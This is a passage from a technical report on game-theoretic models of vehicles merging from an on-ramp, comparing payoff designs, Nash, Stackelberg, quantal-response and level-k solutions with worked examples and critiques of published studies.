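How a payoff term varies across the four cells of the game matters as much as what it measures. If a vehicle's payoff is the sum of one part that depends only on its own action and another that depends only on the other vehicle's action, its best action is the same whatever the other vehicle does, so there is no strong interaction. A model of strong interaction therefore needs at least one term that depends on the combination of the two actions.

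Modellers supply that term in several ways. *An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Merging Decision-Making Considering Social Acceptance for Autonomous Driving* adds a penalty only when the two actions clash. *Should Benevolent Deception be Allowed in EHMI?* (2025), a study of displays that tell other road users what a car will do, counts the acceleration needed to avoid a collision only if the other vehicle does not yield. *Pay to change lanes* (2019) assumes a large negative payoff for both vehicles when neither gives way. DRAC depends on the combination of actions without any added penalty, because it is zero unless the follower is faster.

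### Time on the ramp against a steady speed

In an early game by Liu, Xin, Adam and Ban (2007), each driver has a single aim. The merging driver tries to spend as little time as possible on the acceleration lane, within safety limits, and the main-road driver tries to keep following the car ahead with as few speed changes as possible. The merging driver can change lanes at once or wait for the next gap, and the main-road driver can yield or block.

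Solernou, Paschalidis and colleagues (2021), in *Performance comparison of lane-changing models for merging scenarios in traffic simulation*, rebuilt this game for a driving simulator. Their payoffs are functions of the accelerations each car would need in each of the four cases. They note that the game cannot end in deadlock, because the merging vehicle merges whenever the conflict vehicle yields. This removes the hesitation that dominated the mixed equilibrium of the running example, but only by assuming that a merging driver always notices the other car yielding and merges.

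Liu and his co-authors estimated the payoff parameters from recorded trajectories with a two-level scheme. The lower level takes a trial set of parameters, builds the payoff table for each recorded encounter and finds its equilibrium by solving a linear complementarity problem, which is another way of writing the equilibrium conditions. The upper level compares the equilibrium probabilities with what the drivers did and adjusts the parameters to reduce the sum of the squared differences. The two levels repeat until the sum stops falling.

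This approach has an advantage over fitting each driver separately because it assumes throughout that the drivers react to each other. Its weakness is that when a game has three equilibria, the upper level evaluates the parameters using only the one the solver reached.

Solernou and colleagues tested the game on a simulated three-lane motorway with an acceleration lane only 40 metres long. In the heaviest traffic, it produced about 2,509 merges an hour, against 1,737 for an older rule-based model by Gipps in which other cars don't cooperate with the merging car. It also produced about 736 lane-changing crashes an hour, while the Gipps model produced none. The researchers attribute the crashes to the vehicles playing the game only once, so neither car reconsiders a decision that turns out badly.

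The test was harsh because Solernou and colleagues chose some of the accelerations themselves and let cars accept time gaps as short as 0.4 seconds behind and 0.5 seconds ahead. The 15 metres in the ramp example amount to 0.6 seconds at the conflict vehicle's speed, so the test would allow that merge. The crash counts therefore show what can happen when a game's payoffs control simulated cars without a separate safety check, but they do not measure how well the 2007 payoffs describe drivers.

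### Distance and speed in a reward function

Huang and colleagues give each vehicle two terms, one of which measures the distance between the cars. Written with this report's symbols, the payoffs of the conflict vehicle (U꜀) and the merging vehicle (Uₘ) are

U꜀ = w₁ · (D/v꜀)/tₙ + w₂ · v꜀′/vₙ

Uₘ = w₃ · (A/vₘ)/tₙ + w₄ · D/Dₙ

D is the predicted distance between the two vehicles after a short interval Δt. The current speeds are v꜀ and vₘ, and v꜀′ is the speed the conflict vehicle will have after Δt. The constants tₙ, vₙ and Dₙ are reference values that convert seconds, metres per second and metres into numbers without units.

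The conflict vehicle's first term is about safety. D/v꜀ is the time the vehicle would take to cover the distance to the merging vehicle, currently 15/25, or 0.6 seconds. The second term rewards speed, because Huang and colleagues consider it important to keep main-road traffic moving.

The merging vehicle's first term depends on the room ahead, A, which is the distance to the vehicle ahead on the main road or to the end of the ramp, whichever is shorter. On the example ramp, the lead vehicle is 30 metres away and the lane ends after 60 metres, so A is 30 metres and A/vₘ is 1.5 seconds. The second term rewards distance from the conflict vehicle behind. No term rewards speed itself, so the merging vehicle's only reason to hurry is to get farther from the conflict vehicle.

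The actions enter through the predicted accelerations. If a car's present acceleration is a and its jerk, the rate at which that acceleration is changing, is j, the model predicts

a′ = a + |j|Δt if it does not yield, and a′ = a − |j|Δt if it yields.

The new speed is v + a′Δt, and D is calculated from both cars' speeds and accelerations. Suppose the conflict vehicle is initially travelling at a steady 25 metres per second, its jerk is 0.5 metres per second cubed, and Δt is one second. Its new speed is 25.5 metres per second if it doesn't yield and 24.5 if it does. If acceleration is constant over that second, yielding leaves the cars half a metre farther apart than not yielding.

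If a car's jerk is zero, as it is in perfectly steady motion, both formulas give a′ = a, so the predicted motion and payoff are the same whether or not the car yields. If both cars have zero jerk, all four cells of the table are identical, every pair of strategies is an equilibrium, and the game cannot predict who will go first. A very small jerk is nearly as bad, because measurement noise can determine the result. Solernou and colleagues avoid this problem in their version of the 2007 game by making a yielding car brake at 0.5 metres per second squared or more.

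The payoffs have a second weakness, which jerk does not fix. D is the sum of one part that depends on the conflict vehicle's acceleration and another that depends on the merging vehicle's. In the example, yielding gains the conflict vehicle half a metre and loses it 1 metre per second whether or not the merging vehicle yields, so its better action never depends on the merging vehicle's choice. The merging vehicle's better action doesn't depend on the conflict vehicle's choice either, because the conflict vehicle does not affect the room ahead. Except when the terms balance exactly, each vehicle therefore has a dominant strategy, and the equilibrium probabilities are zero or one.

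Huang and colleagues learn the weights from recorded driving and adjust them as traffic changes, so the predicted action can still switch during an encounter. But the switch comes from changes in the weights and the vehicles' motion, not from one driver's reasoning about the other. Adding a term such as DRAC, or a penalty for conflicting actions, would make each driver's choice depend on the other's again.

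The software also has to project the room ahead, A, forward separately for each action. If it measures A only once, at the current moment, the term adds the same amount to all four of the merging vehicle's payoffs and cannot affect its choice. With a positive w₄, not yielding would then always be better, because accelerating always increases the distance from the car behind.

### From one traffic state to yielding probabilities

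The ramp example can now supply its own payoffs, under these assumptions:

- Each vehicle accelerates at 2 metres per second squared if it does not yield and brakes at the same rate if it yields.
- The software looks two seconds ahead.
- If the merging vehicle does not yield, it has moved into the conflict vehicle's lane by then. If it yields, it is still on the ramp.
- Each vehicle's payoff is its change of speed in metres per second, minus 10 times the DRAC in metres per second squared. The DRAC counts against both vehicles, but only if the merging vehicle has moved across.

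Projecting the motions gives the following results.

| Actions | Merging vehicle's speed | Conflict vehicle's speed | Distance between them | DRAC that counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging vehicle goes, conflict vehicle yields | 24 m/s | 21 m/s | 13 m | 0 |
| Neither yields | 24 m/s | 29 m/s | 5 m | 2.5 m/s² |
| Merging vehicle yields, conflict vehicle goes | 16 m/s | 29 m/s | Side by side | 0 |
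| Both yield | 16 m/s | 21 m/s | 5 m | 0 |

When neither yields, the conflict vehicle is closing a 5-metre gap at 5 metres per second, so the DRAC is 25/10 = 2.5. Each vehicle has gained 4 metres per second, so its payoff is 4 − 10 × 2.5 = −21. The payoffs in the other cells depend only on the changes of speed. As before, the merging vehicle's payoff is listed first.

| | Conflict vehicle yields | Conflict vehicle does not yield |
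|---|---|---|
| Merging vehicle yields | −4, −4 | −4, 4 |
| Merging vehicle does not yield | 4, −4 | −21, −21 |

The two cells in which exactly one vehicle yields are pure equilibria. In the mixed equilibrium, the merging vehicle's expected payoff from going, 4q − 21(1 − q), equals its payoff of −4 from yielding, so q = 0.68. The conflict vehicle's payoffs have the same pattern, so p is also 0.68. Neither vehicle yields in 10 per cent of encounters, both yield in 46 per cent, and each goes first in 22 per cent.

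Counting DRAC only after a merge lets the payoffs distinguish a near-crash from mutual hesitation. When both vehicles accelerate alike or brake alike, their accelerations cancel, and they end up 5 metres apart and closing at 5 metres per second. Predicted distance, time to collision and DRAC are therefore the same in both cases. If DRAC counted in both cells, p and q would fall to 0.34 and neither vehicle would yield in 44 per cent of encounters, because waiting would look as dangerous as going.

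The table also leaves out the end of the ramp. If both vehicles yield, the merging vehicle has 24 metres left at 16 metres per second and would have to brake at 5.3 metres per second squared to stop in time. Penalising that braking at the same weight of 10 lowers its payoff when both yield from −4 to −57. Its own probability of yielding stays at 0.68, but the conflict vehicle's falls to 0.22, and neither yields in 25 per cent of encounters. This plausible addition makes the predicted merge far more dangerous because, in the mixed equilibrium, each vehicle's probability of yielding depends on the other's payoffs.

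### Units, weights and the price of a crash

The weight of 10 also converts between units, making 1 metre per second squared of necessary braking as bad as losing 10 metres per second of speed. Switching the speeds to kilometres per hour without adjusting the weight would raise the speed changes from 4 to 14.4. Not yielding would then be each vehicle's dominant strategy, even though the traffic situation was the same.

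Researchers handle the differing units in several ways. Huang and colleagues divide by reference values. In their work on intersections, Liu and colleagues pass a difference in arrival times and a necessary acceleration through a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, then combine the results into an index of the traffic situation. *Should Benevolent Deception be Allowed in EHMI?* expresses both risk and comfort as accelerations, so no conversion is needed. Payoffs can also be expressed in money, using a value of time for delays and a statistical value of life for crashes, scaled down for lesser injuries. All of these methods still require a judgement about how much each factor matters. For instance, halving the reference time tₙ has the same effect as doubling the weights on the terms that contain it.

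In the worked example, p and q both equal 1 − 3.2/w for any weight w above 3.2.

| Weight on DRAC | p and q | Neither yields | Both yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 4 | 0.20 | 64% | 4% |
| 10 | 0.68 | 10% | 46% |
| 20 | 0.84 | 3% | 71% |

At weights below 3.2, the speed gained by going outweighs the danger even when the other vehicle also goes, so the only equilibrium is that neither yields. Just above 3.2, both going is no longer an equilibrium, and the two outcomes in which one vehicle goes and the other yields replace it. Raising the weight from 3.1 to 3.3 therefore changes the prediction from certain conflict to a game in which one vehicle should give way. Keeping the weight at 10 but omitting the 2 from the DRAC formula gives the same row as a weight of 20.

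The two-second horizon is just as arbitrary. With a horizon of 2.8 seconds and the weight still at 10, the predicted gap when neither car yields is only a metre. The DRAC rises to 12.5, the probability of yielding rises to 0.91, and the chance that neither yields drops from 10 per cent to below 1 per cent. At three seconds the gap is zero and the DRAC is infinite, so a programmer has to cap it, and the cap then determines how heavily the model penalises a crash.

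A payoff that penalises collisions too lightly can make crashing the best choice. *A Game-Theoretic Model of Human Driving and Application to Discretionary Lane-Changes* (Yoo and Langari, 2020) uses a collision index that is 1 when two cars touch and falls towards 0 as the gap widens. This index avoids infinite values, but it also caps the loss from a crash at the weight on the index. In the worked example, the speeds for going and yielding differ by 8 metres per second, so if an index with a weight below 8 replaced DRAC, each vehicle's best action would be to go even into a certain collision.

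Liu and colleagues object that games with hand-set parameters adapt poorly to different drivers and situations. Fitting the weights to data can help, but it does not always produce stable values. *Modeling the Lane-Change Reactions to Merging Vehicles for Highway On-Ramp Simulations* covers the case where the conflict vehicle can change lane. That vehicle's payoff is a weighted sum of its acceleration and several DRAC terms. All the weights are positive, so DRAC has to enter as a negative number for the sum to make sense. One of the DRAC terms is the braking needed behind the car ahead in the next lane. Its weight was 1.8 times the weight on acceleration when fitted to all drivers, 429 times when fitted to those who stayed in lane, and 0.8 times when fitted to those who changed lane.

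Each of the two specialised fits predicted its own kind of driver well, with 97 and 95 per cent accuracy on data held back for testing, but did much worse on the other kind. The single fit was right in 66 per cent of cases. The researchers suspect that the model lacks some factor that drivers respond to, or that drivers differ too much for one set of weights. Removing the term for a driver's preference to stay in lane reduced the success rate for those who stayed from 97 to 51 per cent.

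Arbis and Dixit let their estimated payoffs vary with the class of vehicle and the state of the traffic. Chung and colleagues go further and use data to identify which game the drivers are in. They studied 7,636 lane changes recorded by Waymo's autonomous vehicles in American cities, classified the behaviour of the lane-changing vehicle and the one behind it as cooperative or defective, and estimated payoffs from the speeds and gaps just before the change. They found social dilemmas, in which cooperation is better for both but each driver has a reason to defect, in about 4 per cent of events for the lane-changing vehicle and 11 per cent for the vehicle behind. Few of these were games of chicken, and most were prisoner's dilemmas or stag hunts, games in which mutual cooperation is best but cooperating alone is risky.

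That result fits poorly with the hand-made tables, which are close to Chicken by design, but it does not refute them for a ramp that is about to end. Chung and colleagues studied completed lane changes at average speeds below 25 metres per second, and the two actions in their game describe how a vehicle behaved once the change had begun. They also present the study mainly as a method, because the recordings contain inaccuracies. A modeller who assumes Chicken still needs evidence that the drivers being modelled face its payoffs.

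## Who moves first, and drivers who err

Even with accurate payoffs, the yielding game has two outcomes in which one driver goes and the other yields, and no rule for choosing between them. The Nash equilibrium also assumes that drivers choose simultaneously and never pick the worse action by mistake. In Stackelberg games, one driver chooses before the other, and in quantal response equilibria, drivers can make mistakes.

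### Leaders and followers

In a Stackelberg game, the leader commits to an action, and the follower sees it and picks the best reply. The leader knows the follower's payoffs, so it can predict the follower's best reply r(a) to each action a it could take. It then picks the action that maximizes its own payoff, U(a, r(a)).

In the running example, when one vehicle goes and the other yields, going is worth 3 to the merging vehicle or 2 to the conflict vehicle, and yielding is worth 0. Each gets −1 if both yield and −10 if neither does. Suppose the merging vehicle leads. If it goes, the conflict vehicle yields, because yielding gives it 0 and holding its place gives it −10. If the merging vehicle waits, the conflict vehicle holds its place, and the merging vehicle gets 0. The merging vehicle therefore goes, and the payoffs are (3, 0). If the conflict vehicle leads, it holds its place, the merging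 vehicle waits, and the payoffs are (0, 2).

Fixing the order of moves removes the choice between equilibria, but the modeller's choice of leader then largely determines which vehicle goes first on the road, and the payoffs have little influence. For example, raising the conflict vehicle's gain from 2 to 200 would not help it as a follower, because it would still prefer 0 to −10.

The two drivers also have to agree about who leads. If both believe they lead, they collide, and if both believe they follow, each waits for the other while the merging vehicle runs out of lane. In both cases, each driver reasons correctly from a mistaken belief about the other.

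Software in the merging vehicle may not have enough information to determine whether the other driver accepts the follower's role. Waiting is worth 0 either way, because the other vehicle then goes first. Merging is worth 3 if the other driver accepts the role and −10 if not, so merging is the better choice only when the probability of acceptance is above 10/13, or about 77 per cent. A merging driver can raise that probability by doing something hard to undo, such as putting a wheel over the lane marking.

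### Aggressive and cautious leaders

Yoo and Langari (2020), in *A Stackelberg Game Theoretic Model of Lane-Merging*, make the merging vehicle the leader and the main-road vehicle the follower. The leader can merge or stay on the ramp, and the follower can go straight or move left. If the follower has two equally good replies, the leader assumes it will choose the one that is worse for the leader. If the solution is not to merge yet, the software uses predicted positions to solve two more games and decide whether the merging vehicle should speed up or slow down. The opponent may change, since a merging vehicle that speeds up may try to merge ahead of the lead vehicle on the main road, and one that slows down may have to compete with the car behind the original opponent. The software solves the games again at fixed intervals.

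Each vehicle's payoff is the free distance ahead, up to a limit, minus a penalty. For the merging vehicle the penalties are

merging: D + uT − s

staying on the ramp: D + vT − e

D is the distance a lane change needs, s is the distance to the conflict vehicle, and u is the speed at which that vehicle is closing. The merging vehicle's speed is v, and the distance left on the ramp is e. T is the number of seconds the driver looks ahead. An aggressiveness index from 0 (completely cautious) to 1 (completely aggressive) determines T, which is shorter for more aggressive drivers.

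Shortening T reduces the penalty from the conflict vehicle, but also the one from the end of the lane. In the ramp example, where u is 5 metres per second and v is 20, cutting T from three seconds to one lowers the penalty for merging by 10 and the penalty for staying by 40. On these two terms alone, an aggressive driver is more inclined to stay on the ramp than a cautious one, which is the opposite of what the index should represent.

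The simulated drivers still behaved much as labeled, presumably because aggressiveness also affects other parts of the model, such as the limit on acceleration. In one scenario, a ramp car at 70 km/h met main-road traffic at 80 km/h. It merged ahead of the car it was competing with when its driver was normal or aggressive, but slowed down and merged behind the last car when its driver was cautious. The main-road cars in these runs kept to preset speeds and lanes, so the leader had no follower that could respond.

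Yoo and Langari then gave one main-road car its own game-playing driver and measured how much speed it lost during the merge. A very cautious main-road driver lost the least speed when the merging driver was of normal aggressiveness. It lost more when the merging driver was very cautious, because it braked to help that driver in, or very aggressive, because that driver cut in close. An aggressive main-road driver usually went past and left the ramp car to find another gap. These results suggest that extra caution at a merge can disturb traffic as much as aggression does, but they come entirely from simulation, and Yoo and Langari describe them as semi-quantitative.

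### Leadership among several vehicles

A merge often involves more than two vehicles, and a leader-follower order may be plausible for only some pairs. A car following another in the same lane responds to the car ahead, so the car ahead is a natural leader, but a ramp car and the main-road car beside it have no such order.

Khan, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Solving Mixed-Hierarchy Games with Quasi-Policy Approximations*, solve games that mix leader-follower and simultaneous choices. They represent leadership as a set of trees in which each vehicle has at most one direct leader. A vehicle anticipates the replies of every vehicle below it in its tree. Two vehicles with no chain of leadership between them choose simultaneously, as in a Nash equilibrium.

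Khan and colleagues tried four such structures on one merging scene, in which a car joins a convoy of three. In two of them, the convoy's front car led the merging car in the game, and the merging car went in behind it. In the other two, the merging car went in ahead of the whole convoy. As in the two-car game, the assumed order of moves changed which car went first.

Games with long chains of leaders are hard to solve. A leader has to know how its follower's reply changes with its own plan, and that reply depends on the next follower's, so each extra layer adds higher derivatives to the equations. Khan and colleagues drop the higher derivatives and solve the simplified equations fast enough for real-time planning. Their method accepts only equality constraints, so a rule such as "stay at least five metres away" has to be written as a penalty, which a driver in the model can accept in order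 to go faster.

The user still has to specify the leadership structure. That is reasonable for a team of robots whose designer assigns the roles, but nobody assigns them on a public ramp, and a planner that uses the wrong structure risks the same collisions and stalls as in the two-car game.

### Drivers who sometimes choose the worse action

The Nash and Stackelberg solutions assume that a driver always takes the better action, however small the advantage. McKelvey and Palfrey introduced the quantal response equilibrium (QRE) in 1995 for players who make mistakes, and who make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. In its usual logit form, as *EvoQRE* (2026), a paper on traffic simulation, defines it, the probability of an action is proportional to e^(λU). U is the action's expected payoff, and λ, the rationality parameter, is zero or more. With two actions, the merging vehicle yields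 with probability

p = e^(λU(yield)) / (e^(λU(yield)) + e^(λU(go))).

At λ = 0, the driver is equally likely to choose either action. As λ grows, the driver becomes more likely to choose the better one. The result is an equilibrium because each driver's expected payoffs are based on the other driver's true probabilities. Arbis and Dixit describe this as having beliefs that are correct on average but subject to error.

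In the running example, the merging vehicle expects 13q − 10 from going and −q from yielding, so yielding is better by 10 − 14q. For the conflict vehicle, yielding is better by 10 − 13p. The two probabilities must therefore satisfy

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ(10 − 14q))) and q = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ(10 − 13p))).

A program can solve these by guessing q, computing p, using p to compute a new q, and repeating until neither changes.

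| λ | p | q | Neither yields | Merging vehicle first | Conflict vehicle first | Both yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 16% | 28% | 20% | 35% |
| 1, solution A | 0.02 | 1.00 | below 0.1% | 98% | below 0.1% | 2% |
| 1, solution B | 1.00 | 0.05 | below 0.1% | below 0.1% | 95% | 5% |
| 1, solution C | 0.72 | 0.65 | 10% | 18% | 26% | 47% |

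When λ is small, the equations have a single solution. Above about 0.39 they have three, and at λ = 1 two are close to the pure equilibria and the third is close to the mixed one. Adding errors to the model therefore leaves a single equilibrium only when drivers err so often that, in this example, both fail to yield in about 5 per cent of encounters or more.

As λ becomes very large, solution C tends to the mixed equilibrium, where the merging vehicle yields 77 per cent of the time although its two actions have equal payoffs. *EvoQRE* describes this limit as an even split among the best actions, which recovers the Nash equilibrium. That is right if the payoffs stay fixed, but here they change with the other driver's probabilities.

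One way to choose among the solutions is to start at λ = 0, where there is only one, and follow it as λ rises. In the running example, this path leads to solution A, in which the merging vehicle goes first. If the two vehicles' gains were swapped, the path would lead to the conflict vehicle going first. The rule gives a definite prediction and sensibly favours the vehicle with more to gain, but it is an addition to the QRE and does not follow from the drivers' errors.

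### What errors change

The QRE corrects an odd feature of the mixed equilibrium, in which a driver's own payoffs have no effect on that driver's probability of yielding. When the merging vehicle's gain from going first rises from 3 to 6, its probability of yielding, p, stays the same in the mixed equilibrium. In the QRE at λ = 0.2, p falls from 0.55 to 0.38 and the other driver's probability of yielding, q, rises from 0.64 to 0.73. The merging vehicle therefore goes first in 46 per cent of encounters, up from 28 per cent.

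Doubling every payoff leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged, but in a QRE it has the same effect as doubling λ. Researchers cannot estimate λ and the scale of the payoffs separately from recorded driving, so they usually fix λ and let the payoff weights absorb its effect. *Game-Theoretic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Competitive Human Driving* (Song, 2026) does this explicitly. A large fitted weight on safety can thus mean that drivers care a great deal about safety or that they rarely make mistakes, and values of λ are not comparable between studies with different payoffs.

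Errors can also be combined with an order of moves. In Song's solution method, the leader calculates the probability of each of the follower's replies, uses those probabilities to compute the expected payoff of each of its own actions, and then chooses with errors of its own. If the merging vehicle leads in the running example and λ is 0.2, the conflict vehicle yields 88 per cent of the time when the merging vehicle goes. The merging vehicle's expected payoff is then 1.45 for going and −0.35 for waiting, so it goes 59 per cent of the time. Neither yields in 7 per cent of encounters, against 16 per cent when the two choose at once. This version has one solution at every λ because the follower sees the leader's action before replying.

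In most of the models Song fitted, the leader, who cuts in, gets the same payoff whether or not the follower yields. The follower's response therefore doesn't affect the leader's choice, so these models in effect describe a single driver who errs.

### A QRE fitted to a Californian ramp

Arbis and Dixit fitted a QRE to 45 minutes of traffic recorded in April 2005 at an on-ramp to Interstate 80 in Emeryville, California. They found 735 moments when a ramp car had just pulled clear of the main-road car beside it, and discarded those in which either car was travelling below 10 km/h, leaving 397. Traffic was congested, with ramp cars averaging 31 km/h and main-road cars 17 km/h. In 39 per cent of encounters, the ramp driver merged ahead of the car they had just passed.

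The payoffs have this form, with the ramp driver's first:

| | Main-road driver yields | Main-road driver does not yield |
|---|---|---|
| Ramp driver merges | 0, Y | a₁vₘ², b₁v꜀² |
| Ramp driver does not merge | a₀ + a₂dₘ, Y | a₀ + a₂dₘ, 0 |

where Y = b₀ + b₂d꜀ + b₃Δ₁ + b₄Δ₂.

The cars' speeds are vₘ and v꜀, and their distances from the end of the acceleration lane are dₘ and d꜀. Δ₁ is the lead vehicle's speed minus the main-road car's, and Δ₂ is the ramp car's speed minus the main-road car's. Squared speed represents kinetic energy, and therefore how severe a crash would be. Arbis and Dixit started with initial guesses of 0.4 for the probability of merging and 0.5 for yielding. In each of ten rounds, they estimated the weights and used them to compute new probabilities.

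Both distance weights were positive. Ramp drivers became more likely to merge as the lane ran out, while main-road drivers were more willing to yield early on. Near the end of the lane, merging was therefore more probable than yielding. Arbis and Dixit suggest that some ramp drivers stay on the ramp to get ahead of the main-road queue.

The published version of the study concludes that longer acceleration lanes and lower speed limits on ramps could reduce conflicts. The advice on lane length fits these estimates, but the advice on speed is harder to reconcile with the manuscript, in which drivers coordinated better when the ramp car was faster.

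The drivers' choices interact less in the fitted model than they appear to in the table. At average speeds and distances, waiting is worth about 0.43 to the ramp driver, while merging is worth 0 if the other driver yields and 0.15 if not. Yielding is worth about −2.5 to the main-road driver, and not yielding is worth −2.0 at worst. The ramp driver's dominant strategy is therefore to wait and the main-road driver's is not to yield, so the model attributes any merges in such an encounter to error. (The printed logit formulas have minus signs, as if lower numbers were better, but reading the numbers as payoffs fits both the discussion and the observed share of merges.) Conditions vary a good deal, and merging becomes the better choice closer to the end of the lane. But at average speeds, the ramp driver's best action depends on the other driver only within a few metres of road, so the model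 mostly describes a ramp driver who decides by the remaining distance.

To test the model, Arbis and Dixit split the encounters at random ten times, fitting on 70 per cent and predicting the rest. The test sets averaged 119 encounters, for which the model predicted an average of 44.7 merges and 25.4 yields. The observed averages were 45.3 and 23.0. They conclude that the model reproduces both the average and the spread of decisions. But they computed the spread from the average, with the formula √(Np(1 − p)), so a good match on the average guarantees a good match on the spread.

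A model can also predict the total correctly while getting individual encounters wrong. Somebody who knew only the overall share of merges could have predicted the total about as well. The yielding figures seem inconsistent, because 23 out of 119 is 19 per cent, while in the summary of the same data 54 per cent of main-road drivers yielded. The study shows that a QRE can be fitted to merges, but not whether it predicts them better than a Nash equilibrium or a one-driver model would.

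### Mistakes that fade with time

Drivers may make fewer mistakes as an encounter goes on, since each sees more of what the other is doing. A 2022 model of discretionary lane changes by Wang and co-authors (not the team that reviewed social interactions) includes this effect. According to Song, its parameters are an initial and a final level of rationality, a learning rate that sets how quickly drivers move from one to the other, and a noise term. The payoffs are weighted sums of the acceleration that the Intelligent Driver Model predicts and several DRAC terms.

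In the running example, the size of the errors, 1/λ, falls from 5 towards 1 according to 1/λ = 1 + 4e^(−t), with t in seconds. The learning rate and the two end points are invented for illustration.

| Time | λ | p | q | Neither yields | Both yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 16% | 35% |
| 1 s | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.95 | 4% | 20% |
| 2 s | 0.65 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.3% | 7% |

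The two drivers hesitate at first and then settle into a clear order, which resembles a real merge far more than a fixed mixed equilibrium does. However, the payoffs determine which solution the drivers move towards, so the order is always the same, whatever either driver does along the way.

Wang and co-authors estimated the rationality parameters from NGSIM, the American recording programme that includes the Interstate 80 data. They found that drivers become more rational during a lane change, and reported that over 91.5 per cent of predictions were correct, although Song's retest on German recordings of tight cut-ins gave much worse results. *Modeling the Lane-Change Reactions to Merging Vehicles for Highway On-Ramp Simulations* describes a similar difficulty. With the original parameters, the model predicted a lane change in most cases when applied to merging data. The researchers had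 to change the payoffs, and they did not fit the parameters in the rationality equations.

A formula that depends only on elapsed time also treats a confusing opponent and a clear one alike. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Vehicle Unprotected Left Turns Considering Drivers' Bounded Rationality* (2025) criticizes most earlier models for either fixing the level of rationality or making it follow a set curve. It instead uses a neural network to learn the level from the state of the interaction. This is more flexible, but a rationality parameter that can change with every situation can also hide mistakes in the payoffs. Researchers still use simpler forms of the QRE too, and Chung and colleagues fitted one to lane changes recorded by Waymo's vehicles.

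### Drivers who reason only a few steps

Drivers in a QRE may choose carelessly, but they still judge accurately how likely the other is to yield. The rival level-k model drops this requirement. A level-0 driver follows some simple rule, such as choosing at random. Drivers at higher levels believe that the other driver is exactly one level lower and pick the best reply, so a level-1 driver responds to a level-0 driver and a level-2 driver to a level-1 driver.

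In the running example, a merging vehicle whose opponent goes or yields with equal probability expects −3.5 from going and −0.5 from waiting, so at level 1 it yields. The conflict vehicle expects −4 and −0.5, and also yields. At level 2 each expects the other to yield, so it goes, and at level 3 each yields again. Two level-1 drivers therefore stall and two level-2 drivers collide, but when a level-1 driver meets a level-2 driver, the first yields and the second goes. The model thus reproduces the conflicts that occur when both drivers try to lead or both try to follow. In the model, these conflicts come from wrong beliefs about the other driver. Its weakness is level 0, because the modeller has to invent that level's rule and all the higher levels depend on it.

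Few studies compare the accounts directly. Sarkar and Czarnecki (2021), in *Solution Concepts in Hierarchical Games Under Bounded Rationality*, tested several on about 4,000 road users and 44,000 decision points at a busy city junction. A pure Nash equilibrium with quantal errors in the choice of manoeuvre fitted best, ahead of the models with limited levels of reasoning. That favours the error-based account, at least at a junction where traffic rules determine who should go first for most drivers. Drivers have less guidance at a ramp. Song reports that Chen and colleagues have since replaced the QRE in a lane-change model with a cognitive hierarchy, a relative of level-k reasoning, so the question remains open for lane changes.

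### What a single choice leaves out

The most thorough criticism of these models comes from TU Delft. *Communication-Enabled Interactions in Highway Traffic*, a doctoral thesis (Siebinga, 2024), argues that game theory grew out of one-off decisions, whereas drivers at a merge negotiate continuously and use their cars' movements to signal their intentions. *Modelling communication-enabled traffic interactions* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2023) lists three objections: game models assume that drivers rationally maximise a payoff, they leave out communication, and most offer only a few discrete actions.

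The ramp example confirms the objection about actions. If the merging vehicle moves across now and the conflict vehicle brakes at 2 metres per second squared, the gap between them closes to almost nine metres. If the conflict vehicle brakes at 1 metre per second squared, the gap closes to two and a half metres. Both count as yielding in a two-by-two game. Neither the QRE nor a change in the order of moves fixes this, because both keep the same two actions.

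The evidence against continuous maximising comes from the linked-simulator experiment in which Siebinga and colleagues had nine pairs of people drive towards a merge point. Drivers held a constant acceleration, then changed it abruptly at a few moments, so graphs of their speed look like triangles. A driver who kept recalculating the best action would adjust the pedal all the time. The finding is persuasive about how people control a car, but it is weaker evidence against the idea that they weigh payoffs, because somebody who finds decisions tiring might sensibly make few of them. The experimenters had also asked participants to keep their initial speed, made the steering wheel vibrate when they did not, and told them that this was neither a game nor a race.

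In the same experiment, the chance of going first rose smoothly with a driver's advantage in position, which fits the QRE fairly well. At equal speeds, each extra metre of projected lead at the merge point multiplied the odds of going first by about three. The QRE produces this kind of curve because drivers in the model choose better options more often, but not always. Any model with some randomness also produces it, so the curve does not show whether the drivers were reasoning about each other's payoffs.

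Siebinga and colleagues propose a replacement in which each driver has a plan, a personal limit on acceptable risk, and a belief about where the other car will be, based on watching it move. A driver keeps to the plan until the perceived risk crosses the limit, and then looks for a new plan that is good enough. In *A model of dyadic merging interactions explains human drivers' behavior*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2024) fitted this model to the nine pairs and simulated all 990 trials. The simulations produced 29 collisions, compared with 28 among the human drivers, and an average gap at the merge point of 4.8 metres, compared with 4.5. Simulated drivers with a high tolerance for risk adjusted little and left most of the adjusting to their partners, as in several of the real pairs.

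The model also reproduced misunderstandings. In some trials one driver sped up, then changed strategy and braked, just as the other was braking in response to the original acceleration. A two-by-two table records only that both yielded, not the delay or the misread signal that caused it. The simulated drivers sometimes came to a complete standstill afterwards, which the human drivers never did.

These results do not yet show that the risk-based model outperforms a game-theoretic one, because Siebinga and colleagues did not fit a game-theoretic model to the same data for comparison. They also fitted two risk limits for each driver to the same trials that the model then reproduced, and chose ten other parameters by hand. The test used only the experiment's simplified road.

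Some of the criticism applies more to common traffic models than to game theory itself. A Stackelberg leader influences the follower by making a visible move, which is a simple form of communication. Kang and Rakha's repeated game carries information from one round to the next. The 2023 paper concedes that some approaches estimate part of the other driver's payoffs during the encounter, but adds that they treat the other car's movement as data, not as a deliberate message. It also accepts that game theory can be very suitable for controlling an autonomous vehicle, where the aim is a safe and efficient plan rather than an accurate description of how people drive.

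The QRE partly addresses the objection that game-theoretic models assume perfect rationality. Drivers can make errors, which can shrink over time, and their own stakes affect how hard they push. The model still assumes that drivers know each other's payoffs and hold beliefs that are right on average. A merging driver who sees the conflict vehicle's nose dip under braking learns something about its driver, but an equilibrium computed from average behaviour does not include that information.

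## Judging whether the other vehicle will yield

When the conflict vehicle brakes, the merging driver learns something about the other driver only if drivers differ and the merging driver doesn't already know which kind this one is. Kita's game assumes that each driver knows the other's payoffs. Without that knowledge, they are playing a game of incomplete information.

### Driver types

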